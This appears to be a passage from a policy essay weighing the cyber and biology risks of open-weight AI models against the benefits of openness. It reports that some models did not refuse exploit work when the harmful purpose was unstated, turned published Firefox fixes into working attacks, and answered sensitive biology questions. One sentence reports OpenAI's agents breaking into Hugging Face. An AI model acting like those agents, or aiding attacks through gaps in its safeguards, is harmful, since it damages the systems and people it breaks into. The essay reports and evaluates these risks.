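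*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes the Kimi K3 result as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. Later evidence is less reassuring. In August, Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI reported in October that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

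### Safeguards on recent open models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to develop an attack when the request did not state a harmful purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, but GLM-5.2 had easily outscored human experts on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, so its answers are probably often useful. CAISI's tests also understate the risk because they used versions with the built-in refusals intact.

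Some AI companies outside China also have weak safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, last for safety and also gave failing grades to DeepSeek and the American company xAI. The Index grades companies' practices as a whole, so a failing grade does not mean a company's models are especially capable of harm.

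### Why openness is still valuable

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few universities or governments in poorer countries can afford. With open weights, they can adapt an existing model, for example to a language that commercial developers neglect. Open-weight models can also cost less to run. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with closed models of similar ability.

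Open models also give users independence. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers, and no company can change or withdraw the model it relies on. Customers of Fable 5 lost access in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide because of American export controls. For a user outside the United States, independence may matter more than a few months' difference in ability.

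Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. UK AISI uses them in its own work, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study how the missing knowledge affects the models. More researchers can also look for flaws in an open model, though they may not find them.

Open-weight models also help defenders, who can use them without a company's approval. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

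OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has likewise warned that open models with leading cyber skills would speed up attacks. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the Firefox result gives the warning some support. Government reviews may also miss these models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework apparently does not cover them. National rules would have limited effect on weights that people can download from abroad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the misuse of such models as a shared international interest.

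The benefits of open weights are large enough that a general ban would be a mistake, but keeping those benefits does not require every model to be open. A developer could release most models and withhold any that worst-case tests show to be dangerous. The case for withholding is stronger in biology. Software companies can use a lag of several months to fix flaws found with closed models, whereas the new US rules on DNA screening alone will take about eleven months to take full effect.
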